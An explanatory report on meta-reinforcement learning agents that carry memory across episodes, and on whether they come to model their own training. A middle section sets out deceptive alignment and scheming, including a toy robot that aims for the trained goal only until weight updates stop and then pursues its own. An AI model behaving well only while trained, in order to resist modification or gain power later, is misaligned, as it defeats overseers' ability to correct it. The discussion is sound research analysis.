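# Reinforcement learning agents that adapt across episodes, and what they learn about their own training

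## What does it mean for an agent to adapt across episodes?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent observes its surroundings, picks an action, and receives a reward, which is a number that scores the result. Over many repetitions, a training algorithm adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward. Most such agents learn slowly. Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *RL²* that the best game-playing agents of the time needed the equivalent of almost 40 days of unbroken play to master one Atari game, whereas the human player in the same comparison needed two hours.

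Meta-reinforcement learning is an attempt to close that gap. The trainer (the person or program that chooses the tasks, gives the rewards and updates the agent) sets the agent many related tasks instead of one, and rewards it for getting good at each within a few attempts. If this works, the finished agent uses what it found out in one attempt to do better in the next, with no further training in between.

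### A corridor with a hidden goal

The usual mathematical description of a reinforcement learning problem is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each next state given the current state and action, a distribution over starting states, a reward function, a horizon T (the number of steps before the run stops) and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the current state and action fix the odds of what comes next, so the earlier history adds nothing. A policy is the agent's rule for acting: π(a|s) is the probability of taking action a in state s. An episode is one stretch of interaction, from a start state to the next reset, when the environment goes back to a start state. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected discounted reward in a single episode:

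$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}r_t\right]$$

A small example in *What Is Going On Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?* (Alver and Precup, 2021) shows what this objective misses. An agent starts partway along a corridor. The goal is at the left or right end, and reaching it gives a reward of +10 and ends the episode. The agent observes only its position and current reward.

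Suppose each end is 5 steps from the start and the goal is equally likely to be at either. An agent that guesses correctly arrives in 5 steps, and one that guesses wrongly takes 15, because it walks 5 steps to the empty end and then 10 to the other. The average is 10. Now the environment resets, and the goal stays where it was. An agent whose memory is wiped by each reset will average 10 steps again in this episode and every later one, while an agent that remembers where the goal was needs only 5. Over K episodes, the agent that forgets walks 10K steps on average and the agent that remembers walks 10 + 5(K − 1), which is about half as many when K is large.

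The corridor would be a Markov decision process if the agent knew which end held the goal. Without that knowledge it is partially observable, because the true state consists of the agent's position and the goal's side, and the agent sees only its position. Position alone is not enough to act well even within an episode. On the way back from an empty left end, the agent passes through the cell it started from, and a policy that depends only on current position gives the same action probabilities on both visits. The agent has to act on its history or some summary of it. A summary sufficient for acting well is a belief state, which in this example could be the probability that the goal is on the left. That probability is one half at the start and becomes zero or one once the agent reaches either end.

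*A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) describes the general case the same way. The hidden part of the state is which task the agent currently faces, where a task is an environment with its own rewards and dynamics. This part stays constant while the visible part changes and resets. Tasks can differ in their dynamics rather than in where the reward is. In an example from *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026), the tasks are racing tracks that differ in how slippery they are, and the agent has to drive on a track to find out how much grip it has.

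### Two loops and one objective

A run of episodes during which the agent keeps its memory, normally all on one task, is a trial. Training goes through a great many of them, and each follows the same pattern:

1. A program, the task sampler, draws a task at random. The probabilities it gives to the various tasks are the task distribution.
2. The agent's memory starts from a blank initial value.
3. The agent plays K episodes of that task. At each step its network takes in the current observation, its own last action and the last reward, and the memory changes accordingly.
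4. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the network's weights, the numerical parameters that training tunes, so as to raise the reward the agent collects over trials like this one.

Step 3 is inner adaptation, which is fast and happens in memory. Step 4, repeated many thousands of times, is outer training. The memory may be the internal state of a recurrent network, which updates at every time step, or a record of past time steps that a transformer takes as input.

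Both loops use the reward, one as an input to the network and the other as the signal for adjusting its weights. In *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) removed the reward from the network's inputs and left the other inputs unchanged. Their agents then performed at chance on problems they otherwise solved well.

What outer training maximises is the reward over the whole trial. For K episodes of T steps each, with M for the task, p(M) for the task distribution and θ for the weights, the objective is

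$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{M\sim p(M)}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{(k-1)T+t-1}\,r_{k,t}\right]$$

where r with subscripts k and t is the reward at step t of episode k. The exponent of γ keeps counting through the resets, as though the trial were one long sequence. So a reward in the second episode can give credit to an action in the first. Keeping the memory would not be enough for that. An agent with a persistent memory, but trained only for the reward of the current episode, would still walk straight to a goal it happened to have found. It would have no reason to pay anything now for information that is useful only later.

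In the corridor, the agent looks for the goal and reaches it on the same walk, so it gives up no reward to get information. Wang and colleagues built a problem in which getting information means giving up immediate reward. The agent makes five pulls, each time choosing among eleven arms, as on a row of slot machines. One of the first ten arms gives a reward of 5 and the other nine give 1. The eleventh gives between 0.1 and 1, and the exact amount identifies the arm that gives 5. We can treat each pull as an episode and the five pulls together as a trial. If only the current pull counted, the eleventh arm would be a mistake, with an expected reward of 0.55 against 1.4 for a random choice among the others. Over five pulls without discounting, starting with the eleventh arm and then using the good one brings an expected 0.55 + 4 × 5 = 20.55, while trying the ordinary arms one after another,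 and staying with the good one once it is found, brings 11 on average. The trained agent pulled the eleventh arm first and then stayed with the good one.

Beck and colleagues describe a variant of the objective with a free exploration period, in which the first few episodes do not count towards the total. They note that this encourages riskier exploration. An agent that knows it has more episodes to come does not always explore more. DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, a large transformer-based system described in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), receives the number of remaining episodes as an input, but its scores in the first episode were almost exactly the same whether the trial had one episode or eight. Its developers left open whether this is the best policy for their tasks or a limitation of the training, which counted every episode's reward and discounted the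 later ones, and so may have favoured quick returns.

An agent with inner adaptation improves from one episode to the next. Duan and colleagues trained an agent on small random mazes, with two episodes per trial, and tested it on separately generated layouts. Its successful paths averaged 52.4 steps in the first episode and 39.1 in the second, and in 91.7% of the mazes the second path was as short as the first or shorter. These figures come from the best of several training runs, which varied a good deal. Even the best agent sometimes forgot where the target was and searched for it again.

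### Three boundaries

Training an agent to adapt across episodes involves two kinds of reset and a third boundary, the weight update, which has its own timing.

| Boundary | What changes | What carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Environment reset | Positions and objects return to a start state | The task, the agent's memory, the weights |
| Memory reset | The memory returns to its initial value, normally as a new task begins | The weights |
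| Weight update | The weights shift slightly | The memory, if the update falls inside a trial |

An agent adapts across episodes when its memory keeps information after the environment resets. In Duan and colleagues' design, the agent also receives a flag when an episode ends, so it does not have to infer the reset from a sudden change of scene.

The memory reset is much stricter. It erases whatever the agent knew about this particular corridor, leaving only what outer training has put into the weights. The weights can usefully store that the goal is always at one end or the other, and how often it is at each, but not that it is on the left, because that may change in the next trial. They are also poorly suited to learning patterns in the order of trials. If a trainer strictly alternates the goal between left and right, an agent whose memory starts blank each trial can't distinguish this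 from a coin toss, unless the weight updates are so large that a single trial can substantially change the policy.

Weight updates don't have to line up with the boundaries between episodes or trials. Hoppmann and Scholz describe a setup in which the weights change once every K episodes, and so always between trials. Larger systems often don't follow this pattern. The Adaptive Agent's learner processes experience in windows of 80 steps, while its episodes last from 75 to 300 steps and its training trials contain up to six episodes. In one of Wang and colleagues' experiments, the learner processed 100 steps at a time and a trial could last 3,600. In setups like these, the weights can change in the middle of a trial, and the agent then continues with a memory produced by slightly older weights.

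During training, an agent may do better in its second episode because it remembers the first, or because its weights have improved in the meantime. The standard way to separate these causes is to freeze the weights and test the agent on new tasks. Wang and colleagues set the learning rate to zero for their tests, so any improvement within a trial had to come from memory.

Some meta-reinforcement learning methods instead change the agent's weights in the inner loop. In Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning (MAML), which Beck and colleagues present alongside the memory-based approach, the agent collects some episodes, takes a gradient step on them and continues with the adjusted policy. Outer training searches for starting weights from which a few such steps greatly improve the policy. Agents that adapt by memory alone more cleanly separate knowledge of the present task, which is in the memory, from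 knowledge of tasks in general, which is in the weights.

### "Trial" and "episode" trade places

The literature does not agree on what to call these units.

| Work | Stretch between environment resets | Run on one task with memory kept |
|---|---|---|
| Duan and colleagues | episode | trial |
| Beck and colleagues | episode | trial, or lifetime |
| Alver and Precup | episode | trial |
| *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* | trial | episode |
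| Wang and colleagues | trial (one arm pull, or one choice between two images) | episode |

The DeepMind team knowingly reversed Duan and colleagues' terms, explaining in a footnote that research on human behaviour uses "trial" for the short unit. Calling the whole run of attempts an "episode" also makes some mathematical sense. If the hidden task is treated as part of the state, as Beck and colleagues do, the run becomes a single episode of one larger, partially observable problem, which is the episode for the purposes of outer training.

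Because of this swap, the same sentence can have opposite meanings in different papers. The Adaptive Agent is designed to adapt across what Duan and colleagues call episodes, but its developers write that its memory resets at episode boundaries. In Duan and colleagues' vocabulary, that would describe an agent that can't adapt across episodes. Wang and colleagues also reset the memory at the start of each "episode", which for them is when a new task begins. From here on, this report follows Duan and colleagues' usage and converts the other works' terms to match.

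### Knowing where episodes come from

Suppose the task sampler in the corridor example puts the goal on the left in nine trials out of ten. An agent that has learned this goes left before it has observed anything about the current task, and it needs 6 steps on average in its first episode, compared with 10 for an agent that doesn't know the odds.

Trained agents do gain in this way. Wang and colleagues trained some agents on pairs of slot-machine arms whose chances of paying out always summed to one, so pulling one arm also gave evidence about the other. They trained other agents on pairs with independent chances. The first group did better on linked arms but worse on independent ones, where they relied on a connection that no longer existed. Both results make sense if outer training had fitted the agents to the way their trainer generated problems, although this fit could take many forms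 inside a network. Duan and colleagues describe the task distribution as a prior, meaning expectations held before any evidence, that they want to distil into the agent.

An agent that adapts across episodes earns more reward by knowing how its episodes are generated. The task sampler that generates them is part of the training process, as are the reset rule, the reward rule, the weight updates and the designers' goals. Does an agent that has learned the distribution of its episodes therefore have a partial model of its own training, or has it only learned what its world tends to be like?

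## What would count as a model of the training process?

Two people could agree on every fact about the agent that goes left because the goal is on the left nine times in ten, and still disagree about whether it has a partial model of its training. One might count the placement of goals as part of training, while the other counts it as part of the corridor. Or they might disagree about how much has to happen inside the agent before it counts as having a model. Experiments can't settle either disagreement until we define "training" and "model".

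### Six parts and the traces they leave

The training process is everything that shapes the agent, which is too much to ask about at once, so the table divides it into six parts. The division is provisional, and some items could fit in more than one part, such as the discount factor, which could go under the reward rule or episode structure.

| Part | In the corridor | What an agent can observe of it |
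|---|---|---|
| Task sampler | The goal is on the left in nine trials out of ten | One draw per trial |
| Episode structure | Each trial has two episodes, and every reset puts the agent back at the start | The resets, plus any flag or count of remaining episodes among its inputs |
| Reward rule | Reaching the goal brings +10 | The rewards, if they are among its inputs, but not how much each one counts in training |
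| Curriculum | The corridor gets longer once the agent does well | The current length |
| Weight updates and selection | The weights shift after each trial, and the trainer keeps the best of several runs | Almost nothing |
| Designers' aims | The designers want to know whether memory improves search | Nothing directly |

The agent's memory covers only one trial, so any knowledge of how often the sampler picks each task must be stored in the weights. Knowledge of a curriculum must be stored there too, but it is harder to learn because the tasks keep changing while the weights adjust.

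Rewards that look the same to the agent can count differently in training. If training includes a free exploration period, an agent can receive +10 both during that period and after it, but only the later reward counts toward the objective.

Weight updates are even harder to observe. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019), a theoretical paper on trained systems that pursue objectives of their own, suggests that an agent might detect updates through any state it carries from one step to the next. Agents whose weights change in the middle of a trial have this opportunity, but each update is small and would give them only a faint signal to learn from.

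The agent can learn about its designers' aims only through the other five parts, unless its inputs include information about AI. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that forecasts technology stocks and receives data on current AI techniques, from which it might infer its own situation. Language models are trained on a lot of text about AI, and researchers have tested what these models have learned about their own training.

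### Five grades of having a model

A rock carries information about the temperature, just as a thermometer does. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) argues that only the thermometer has the function of representing it. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) further distinguishes whether an internal state carries information, whether that information is useful for the agent's goals, whether its format makes it usable, and whether the agent uses it. The signal leaving the retina contains the identity of the object in view, but in a form that needs much more processing before it is usable. A rat's brain may hold an easily readable record of the texture of a maze's walls that doesn't help the rat find food.

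These distinctions suggest a rough five-grade scale for the training process. It, too, is provisional, and no theory of representation yields exactly these grades.

| Grade | What it takes | For the nine-in-ten odds |
|---|---|---|
| As-if behaviour | The agent acts as one that knew would act | It goes left first |
| Information | An observer can decode the fact from the agent's memory or weights | The odds are recoverable from the network |
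| Use | The agent's actions depend on that information | Altering what the network stores about the odds alters which way it goes first |
| Prediction under change | The agent gets it right after the trainer changes the part | Given some sign that the odds have reversed, it goes right first |
| Self-location | The agent represents that the process shapes this very agent | It represents that finding the goal on the left now will make it likelier to go left in future |

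An agent's grade can differ from one part of the training process to another. For example, it might use the task sampler's probabilities but have no model of weight updates.

As-if behaviour is easy to observe, but very different internal mechanisms can produce it. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns it on. The trainer rewards the light. An agent that pursues the light and one that pursues button presses will behave identically, even though the ten-second delay before the reward shows that the trainer is rewarding the light. Some theorems allow an internal world model to be inferred from competent behaviour, but they assume competence over a wide range of goals or tasks.

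Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, gives the most practical account of information and use. She proposes three criteria for when a pattern of activity in a network represents a property: the pattern carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the pattern could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property. She calls the criteria building blocks, so they aren't strict necessary and sufficient conditions. She wrote with language models in mind, but the criteria transfer easily to an agent's memory.

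Her test for information is a probe, a separate classifier that takes the activity h as input and predicts the property Z. The quantity of interest is the mutual information

$$I(Z;h)=H(Z)-H(Z\mid h)$$

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property beforehand and H(Z|h) is the uncertainty left once we know the activity. A probe's expected error, measured as cross-entropy, can't be lower than H(Z|h). So H(Z) minus that error is a floor under the mutual information. If the goal is equally likely to be at either end, H(Z) is one bit, and a probe that reads the goal's side from the agent's memory with an error of 0.1 bits shows that the memory holds at least 0.9 bits about it.

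This works for the goal's side because the side varies from trial to trial, while the sampler's odds stay fixed. If the odds are nine in ten in every trial, H(Z) is zero, and by this measure nothing in the agent can carry information about them. To test whether a network contains its sampler's odds, a researcher has to vary them, for example by training many agents under different odds and checking whether a probe can predict each agent's odds from its network. The same problem applies to every part of the training process that is constant for any one agent, and there are several. Finding the current task in an agent's memory with a probe doesn't show that the agent also contains the task distribution.

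Harding tests whether a system uses information about a property by removing that information from the system's activity until no plausible probe can find it, while leaving what probes find about other properties roughly unchanged. If performance then degrades in the expected way, the system was using the information. A language model that tracks whether a subject is singular should waver between "is" and "are" after the removal. A new preference for "was" would suggest that the intervention had damaged something else. In the corridor with even odds, erasing information about the goal's side from the agent's activity between episodes should make the agent search again. In practice nobody can control for every other property, and Harding accepts that the evidence for a representation comes in degrees.

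To test for misrepresentation, the experimenter corrects the agent's memory after it fails. Suppose the agent previously found the goal on the right but now walks left. If writing "right" into its memory makes it turn round, a misrepresentation explains the mistake. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, rejects this criterion because accuracy and success are only loosely connected. A map of Toronto that is accurate only about the highways still works for a driver who stays on them. Yetman instead requires that the information enable robust behaviour, which still succeeds when surrounding conditions change a little, and that the state play a causal role in the mechanism that produces this behaviour.

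Robustness separates a representation from a look-up table, a stored list of inputs with their outputs. A multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 can't give 13 × 12. Yetman's example of robustness is Othello-GPT, a network that its developers trained to continue lists of moves in the board game Othello, with no description of the rules or the board. They retrained it on data with a quarter of the game tree missing. On ordinary games it still made legal moves 99.98% of the time, against 99.99% for the original. Yetman regards such tests as strongly suggestive rather than conclusive.

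A comparable test for the corridor would reverse the odds, so that the goal is on the right nine times in ten. An agent whose weights hold only a fixed tendency to go left will keep going left at the start of every trial, and its first episode will take 14 steps on average instead of 6. To do better, it needs some way to detect the reversal, such as a coloured start cell or a memory that lasts for several trials. It also needs to have learned that the odds can vary. Ordinary training gives it little reason to learn this if the odds never change.

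Later grades are not more correct than earlier ones and need not include them, as Baker and colleagues say of their own levels. For example, a language model might produce true sentences about how its developer trained it without that information affecting anything else it did.

### What arguments about deception require

Self-location matters mostly because of a worry about AI safety: that a system might behave well in training because it is in training. The systems that concern Hubinger and colleagues are themselves optimisers, which search among possible actions or plans for ones that score well on an internal objective. The paper calls them mesa-optimizers and picks out the agents of Wang and colleagues and Duan and colleagues as belonging to the line of existing research that seemed closest to producing them. A mesa-optimizer's objective may differ from the one that training rewards.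 If it performs well only to stop training from changing its objective, the paper calls it deceptively aligned, and gives three conditions for this to happen:

1. Its objective extends across weight updates.
2. It can model the fact that training is selecting it for a particular objective, and has some model of what that objective is.
3. It expects the threat of modification to go away eventually.

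In a toy example, a robot on a small grid wants to reach corner B, but training rewards it for reaching corner A. There are five runs, and weight updates can follow only the first two. If the robot goes to B in the first run, an update makes it seek A from then on, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in the first two runs and B in the rest, it reaches B three times.

Knowing where goals tend to be does not help with that calculation. The robot has to connect what it does now with a later change in itself, which is self-location applied to weight updates. Hubinger and colleagues note, however, that the system need not represent the optimiser, or even infer that one exists, as long as it models the pressure it is under. Its model can also leave out the designers and their aims.

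They also describe a gradual route to this knowledge. Small pieces of information about the training objective can raise the score, for example by improving the system's prior over the tasks it is likely to get, so training can add them one at a time. In principle, a system could learn the effects of weight updates like any other regularity. The corridor agent takes the first of these steps, because each improvement in its estimate of the odds saves it some walking. The later steps are more doubtful. Representing that its weights will change doesn't save the agent any steps in any trial, so there is no similar gradual pressure to learn this unless the set-up makes updates affect reward. They acknowledge that a prior over tasks may have no direct bearing on what the system is trying to achieve, and they describe their analysis as speculative.

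In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) considers the related possibility that a system performs well in training as part of a strategy for gaining power later. This requires situational awareness, which means the system understands that it is a model in a training process, what that process rewards, and broadly how the world works. Carlsmith separates general information, such as how machine learning works, from self-locating information, such as which model this is and which reward signal is training it. He isn't sure how much self-locating information scheming needs, because a system could conclude that it will do better by scoring well now, whoever it is and whatever the date.

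Scheming also requires goals that extend beyond the episode, which Carlsmith treats as a separate condition. A system could understand its training in detail but still care only about the next reward.

### A whole trial is one of Carlsmith's episodes

Carlsmith uses "episode" to mean the period after an action over which training directly penalises the system for ignoring the action's consequences. If training runs from January to July, no update can depend on anything that happens after July, so the period is at most six months and may be much shorter. He calls this the incentivised episode and contrasts it with the intuitive episode, which is any natural-looking unit that developers choose to call an episode, such as a game of chess or the stretch between environment resets.

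The objective from the previous section tells us how long the incentivised episode is in meta-reinforcement learning. Number the steps of a trial from 1 to N, straight through the resets, and write hᵢ for everything the agent has observed up to step i. The standard formula for the direction in which to adjust the weights is

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_i\mid h_i)\sum_{j=i}^{N}\gamma^{\,j-1}r_j\right]$$

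The inner sum, the credit for the action at step i, continues through the resets and stops at step N. Training therefore directly penalises an agent for ignoring its next attempt at the same task, but not for ignoring the next trial. The whole trial is one episode in Carlsmith's sense.

The first pull in the eleven-arm problem gives up immediate reward for more reward later in the same trial. Training rewards the agent over the whole trial, so this is not an example of a goal beyond the training horizon. To show such a goal, an agent would have to give up reward in one trial for the sake of later trials.

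In real systems, the episode boundary can be less clear. Learners that update on short windows of experience typically use a learned estimate of future reward for the rest of the trial. Carlsmith counts only consequences that occur before the update, not predicted ones, so on a strict reading his episode would end with the window, even though training still pushes the agent to prepare for its next attempt. Selection can also lengthen the horizon. In one of his examples, developers train 1,000 agents on 100 games of StarCraft each and keep the one that does best in the last game, which favours agents that sacrifice earlier games to do better in the last, if that is possible.

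The two safety accounts also differ when weights are updated mid-trial. If an agent's weights change many times during a long trial and it cares about the end of that trial, its objective extends across weight updates. This meets a literal reading of the first of Hubinger and colleagues' conditions, yet the agent cares about nothing beyond the episode as Carlsmith defines it. It would also have little to gain from influencing the updates, because a single gradient step changes so little. So when updates fall inside a trial, an objective that extends across them is weak evidence of anything worrying.

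### How high to set the bar

One practical reason to set a low bar is that counting any state that carries information lets researchers measure something now, without first agreeing on what representation is. A low bar also helps with safety, because if knowledge of training arrives in small pieces, researchers who look only for full situational awareness will notice the change late. And as-if behaviour has consequences. The agents that Wang and colleagues trained on linked arms did worse on independent ones, and would have done so whether or not they had anything that deserved to be called a model.

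A low bar for representation admits nearly everything. On the loosest usage, as Baker and colleagues point out, effects represent their causes, so green leaves represent past sunlight. Every trained network would then represent its training process, because its weights are an effect of training. Yetman's example of a map of Toronto shows why this usage is too loose. The map carries information about the ink at the factory that printed it, but it doesn't represent the ink, because no one uses that information to navigate.

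Requiring self-location would exclude the spam filter, but it would probably also exclude every small maze-running agent by definition, whatever experiments showed about its grasp of the task sampler. There is also a risk of making the requirements stricter indefinitely. Carlsmith is wary of the claim that a language model has merely memorised facts about itself. If a system uses such a fact coherently across its behaviour, he thinks real understanding should be the default hypothesis.

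A middle standard seems the most useful. An agent has a partial model of some part of its training if it uses information about that part and behaves correctly when the part changes, provided it has had evidence of the change. This standard excludes the spam filter and the fixed habit of going left, and an experimenter can apply it to an agent with no notion of itself. Claims about deceptive alignment or scheming also require self-location.

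Even under the middle setting, passing the test for the task sampler would show that the agent models part of its training, but not that it models that part as training. If the wind, rather than a program, had placed the goals in the corridor with the same odds, the agent would have ended up with the same weights. An agent that could adjust to new odds would adjust equally well whether a trainer or the weather had changed them.

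## How do agents carry what they learn from one episode to the next?

The corridor agent has to remember one bit after the reset: which end had the goal. A maze agent has to remember a route, and an agent facing ten slot-machine arms needs a tally for each. The agent has to learn which details of the last episode are worth keeping, and the main designs differ in what trains it to do so. They also differ in how much information they give the agent about the episodes, such as when one ends and how many remain. Episode structure is among the parts of training that show up most plainly in an agent's inputs, so it is a good place to look for evidence that the agent has a partial model of its training.

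### A hidden state that survives the reset

RL² trains an agent using reward alone. The agent is a recurrent network, which keeps a list of numbers called its hidden state and recalculates the list at every step from its old values and the new input. The list has 256 numbers in the version by Duan and colleagues. In the outline of training below, s, a, r and d stand for the observation, last action, last reward and end-of-episode flag that the network receives as input.

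```
set the weights at random
repeat:
    for each trial in the batch:
        draw a task from the task distribution
        h <- blank memory
        a, r, d <- placeholders (no last action, reward or flag yet)
        for episode 1 to K:
            s <- a start state of the task
            until the episode ends:
                h <- network(h, s, a, r, d)
                a <- action drawn from the policy, given h
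                s, r, d <- the environment's response to a
        join the K episodes into one sequence
    compute returns along each joined sequence
    adjust the weights to make high-return actions likelier
```

Joining a trial's episodes into one makes training count reward over the whole trial. The software library garage, which includes an implementation of RL², joins them before it calculates returns. Duan and colleagues also tried networks that wiped part of the hidden state at every reset, and found no improvement.

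Wang and colleagues used a similar network, but it had only 48 units in most experiments and received no end-of-episode flag. On slot-machine problems, their agent instead received the number of the current pull. Since every trial in the basic version had exactly 100 pulls, that number also indicated how many pulls were left.

Slot machines are a good test of a memory trained only by reward, because strong hand-designed methods exist for them. With 5 arms and 10 pulls, Duan and colleagues' agent collected an average reward of 6.7, against 6.6 for the Gittins index, a classical method that the experimenters supplied with the true task distribution. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, the agent fell behind, with 438.9 against 463.7. Either the network was too limited to keep track of 50 arms, or the training had failed to find the right weights. The experimenters then trained the same network to imitate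 recorded play by the Gittins method, and it did as well as that method. So the network could store what it needed, and the problem lay in the outer training.

Trial length also affects what the agent learns. On random problems with ten states and five actions, the agent earned 156.2 over trials of 10 episodes, while the best hand-designed algorithm earned 150.2. Over 100 episodes, the agent earned 1,913.7, but the best hand-designed algorithm earned 1,973.9. Duan and colleagues suggest that 10 episodes are too few to estimate the 140 unknown quantities in such a problem, and that an agent trained on short trials learns to stop exploring sooner. If they are right, the weights encode a fact about episode structure that is not given in any of the inputs. This is as-if behaviour on the scale from the previous section.

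### Teaching the memory to name the task

Reward is an indirect teacher. In the corridor, the only sign that the agent should have remembered "left" is a somewhat shorter walk later on. But the trainer knows which task it drew, and Humplik, Galashov and colleagues (2019), in *Meta reinforcement learning as task inference*, put that knowledge to use. Their agent contains a separate recurrent network, the belief network, which reads the history of the trial and predicts a description w of the task, such as the angle at which a target lies or the probability that each arm pays out. Training maximises

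$$\sum_i\sum_t \log b_\theta\!\left(w^i\mid\tau^i_{0:t}\right)$$

where τ with subscript 0:t is everything observed in trial i up to step t, and b is the probability that the belief network gives to the true description at that point. The activity of its top layer then goes to the networks that choose actions and estimate value. The labels are needed only in training. Afterwards the belief network runs on the history alone.

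Separating task inference from action selection lets the belief network learn from old data. What can be inferred about the task from a history doesn't depend on which policy produced it, as long as that policy had no access to the task label.

On slot machines, every version of this extra supervision sped up learning compared with an RL²-type agent. The fastest learners had no memory in the network that chose actions, so everything they carried forward had to pass through the belief network. This is good evidence that a belief about the task can hold most of what an agent needs to carry forward. Such a belief leaves out the current time, as Humplik and colleagues mention, so even a perfect belief about which arm is best does not include how many pulls remain.

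In the hardest environment, a rolling robot had to discover a hidden sequence of up to four neighbouring tiles on a 3×3 grid. Touching a wrong tile switched off the lights and sent the robot back to the start of the sequence, and it had to remember failed attempts from more than 100 steps earlier. Predicting the sequence itself was the most effective form of supervision, but agents still transferred much less well to sequences held out from training than in the simpler environments, where 100 training tasks or fewer had been enough.

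Humplik and colleagues treat a trial as one continuous run, with any resets built into the environment, rather than dividing it into a set number of episodes. In one experiment, a robot searches a semicircle for a hidden target. Each time the robot reaches the target, the environment gives it a reward of +1 and puts it back at the centre, until 50 seconds have passed. A faster robot therefore gets more attempts. An agent that masters this task has learned something about episode structure, but it has learned it as it would any other feature of the environment.

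### Learning the task by prediction

Labels aren't always available, so *VariBAD* (Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues, 2019) replaces them with a prediction problem. A recurrent network, the encoder, turns the history so far into a probability distribution over m, a short list of numbers (five in the experiments) that represents the task. A decoder predicts states and rewards given m. The policy chooses actions given the current state and the whole distribution over m, so it has access to the encoder's uncertainty as well as its best guess.

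Writing φ, θ and ψ for the weights of the encoder, decoder and policy, and H⁺ for the number of steps in a trial, the objective to maximise is

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi,\theta,\psi)=\mathbb{E}_{p(M)}\left[J(\psi,\phi)+\lambda\sum_{t=0}^{H^+}\mathrm{ELBO}_t(\phi,\theta)\right]$$

with

$$\mathrm{ELBO}_t=\mathbb{E}_{\rho}\left[\mathbb{E}_{q_\phi(m\mid\tau_{:t})}\big[\log p_\theta(\tau_{:H^+}\mid m)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q_\phi(m\mid\tau_{:t})\,\|\,p_\theta(m)\big)\right]$$

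J is the expected reward over the trial, λ sets the relative weight of prediction, and ρ is the distribution of histories that the current policy produces. The first term in the ELBO (evidence lower bound) scores the decoder's predictions of every next state and reward, given the actions taken. The encoder receives the history only up to step t, but the decoder must predict the whole trial, so m has to capture what the past implies about places the agent has not visited. The second term penalizes the encoder for the difference between its belief distribution and a prior. Zintgraf and colleagues set this prior to the belief from the previous step, so the belief should change only when new evidence improves the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty.

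In the corridor, m would come to separate left from right, because no other difference between tasks helps to predict the reward.

Without the decoder and its objective, this design reduces to RL². In practice the two differ more than the formula suggests, because Zintgraf and colleagues found that they could usually stop the reward signal from reaching the encoder. The memory then holds whatever helps prediction, and the policy has to work with that. The decoder isn't needed after training, but it is still useful for inspecting the belief.

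They tested the method on a 5×5 grid with a hidden goal, 15 steps per episode and four episodes per trial. The decoder predicted no reward for cells the agent had already searched, and the agent searched the rest until it found the goal. Four of 20 training runs arrived at exactly the best possible search strategy. None of the RL² runs did, though both methods came very close.

The policy in this design receives the state and the belief, but not the number of episodes left. Zintgraf and colleagues write that the best balance between exploring and exploiting depends heavily on the time remaining, but the missing count does little harm on their grid. Every cell without the goal gives a reward of −0.1 per step whether the agent searches or stands still, so the agent never gains by giving up the search.

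### What a reset does to the memory

A reset between episodes can damage an agent's memory even when the memory isn't erased. Zintgraf and colleagues also trained agents to control simulated bodies. Each trial had two episodes of 200 steps, and the agents received a "done" flag that marked the reset. In one task, a cheetah-like body had to run at an unknown target speed. The RL² agent sometimes performed worse after the reset, although the target speed had not changed and the agent's hidden state had carried over.

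They offer two tentative explanations. One is that the reset abruptly changes the body's position and speed, which may push the hidden state somewhere that no longer represents the task. The other is that the flag only signals that a reset has happened, and the network still has to learn through outer training to keep information about the task and discard information about where the body was.

The other explanation is that the agent stops keeping the target speed in memory once it reaches that speed, because it can then infer the task from how fast it is running. The reset returns its speed to nearly zero, so that information is lost. The variBAD encoder is less exposed to this problem because its training requires it to represent the task throughout.

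Neither explanation has much direct support. Zintgraf and colleagues add that a detail of their implementation might be the cause, and that Mishra and colleagues did not see the problem in 2017.

A similar drop appeared on the grid when they trained agents on four episodes and then ran them for six. The RL² agent got worse after the fourth episode, which they attributed to instability in its 128-number hidden state. The variBAD agent's belief had already settled and did not change. So an agent that has learned to handle the resets in its training can still get worse after an additional one.

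### The Adaptive Agent

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* applies the RL² recipe at a much larger scale. It uses XLand, a simulated 3D world whose tasks are built from a small language of goals and rules. A goal is a condition, such as holding a black cube, and the agent earns reward for as long as the condition is true. A rule might replace a yellow sphere and a black cube with a purple cube when the two come close together. Some or all of the rules may be hidden from the agent. The language allows at least 10⁴⁰ tasks. The single-player agent trained on a pool of 25 billion of them, with a curriculum that favoured tasks at the edge of its ability.

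At each step the agent receives a camera image, the goal, any visible rules, its last action and reward, the time, and the number of episodes remaining.

In one hand-made test task, the agent must hold a black cube that doesn't exist at the start. One hidden rule creates the cube when the agent joins the right pair of objects, and another destroys the objects if it joins the wrong pair. A mistake ruins the episode, but the reset brings the objects back, so an agent that remembers the mistake can avoid it in the next episode. The Adaptive Agent tried combinations in early episodes and later collected the right objects more directly. By the eighth episode, it scored close to an agent that had received extra training on the test tasks.

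The agent uses a transformer that stores its internal activity for past steps, rather than a single hidden state, and looks back over the store when choosing an action. In the main single-player version, the store covers 1,800 steps, or six episodes of the maximum length. A plain recurrent network of the same overall size failed to adapt, but it recovered most of the transformer's performance when the developers let it look back at 64 stored states. Being able to consult particular moments from the past therefore seems to matter more here than which of the two kinds of network is used.

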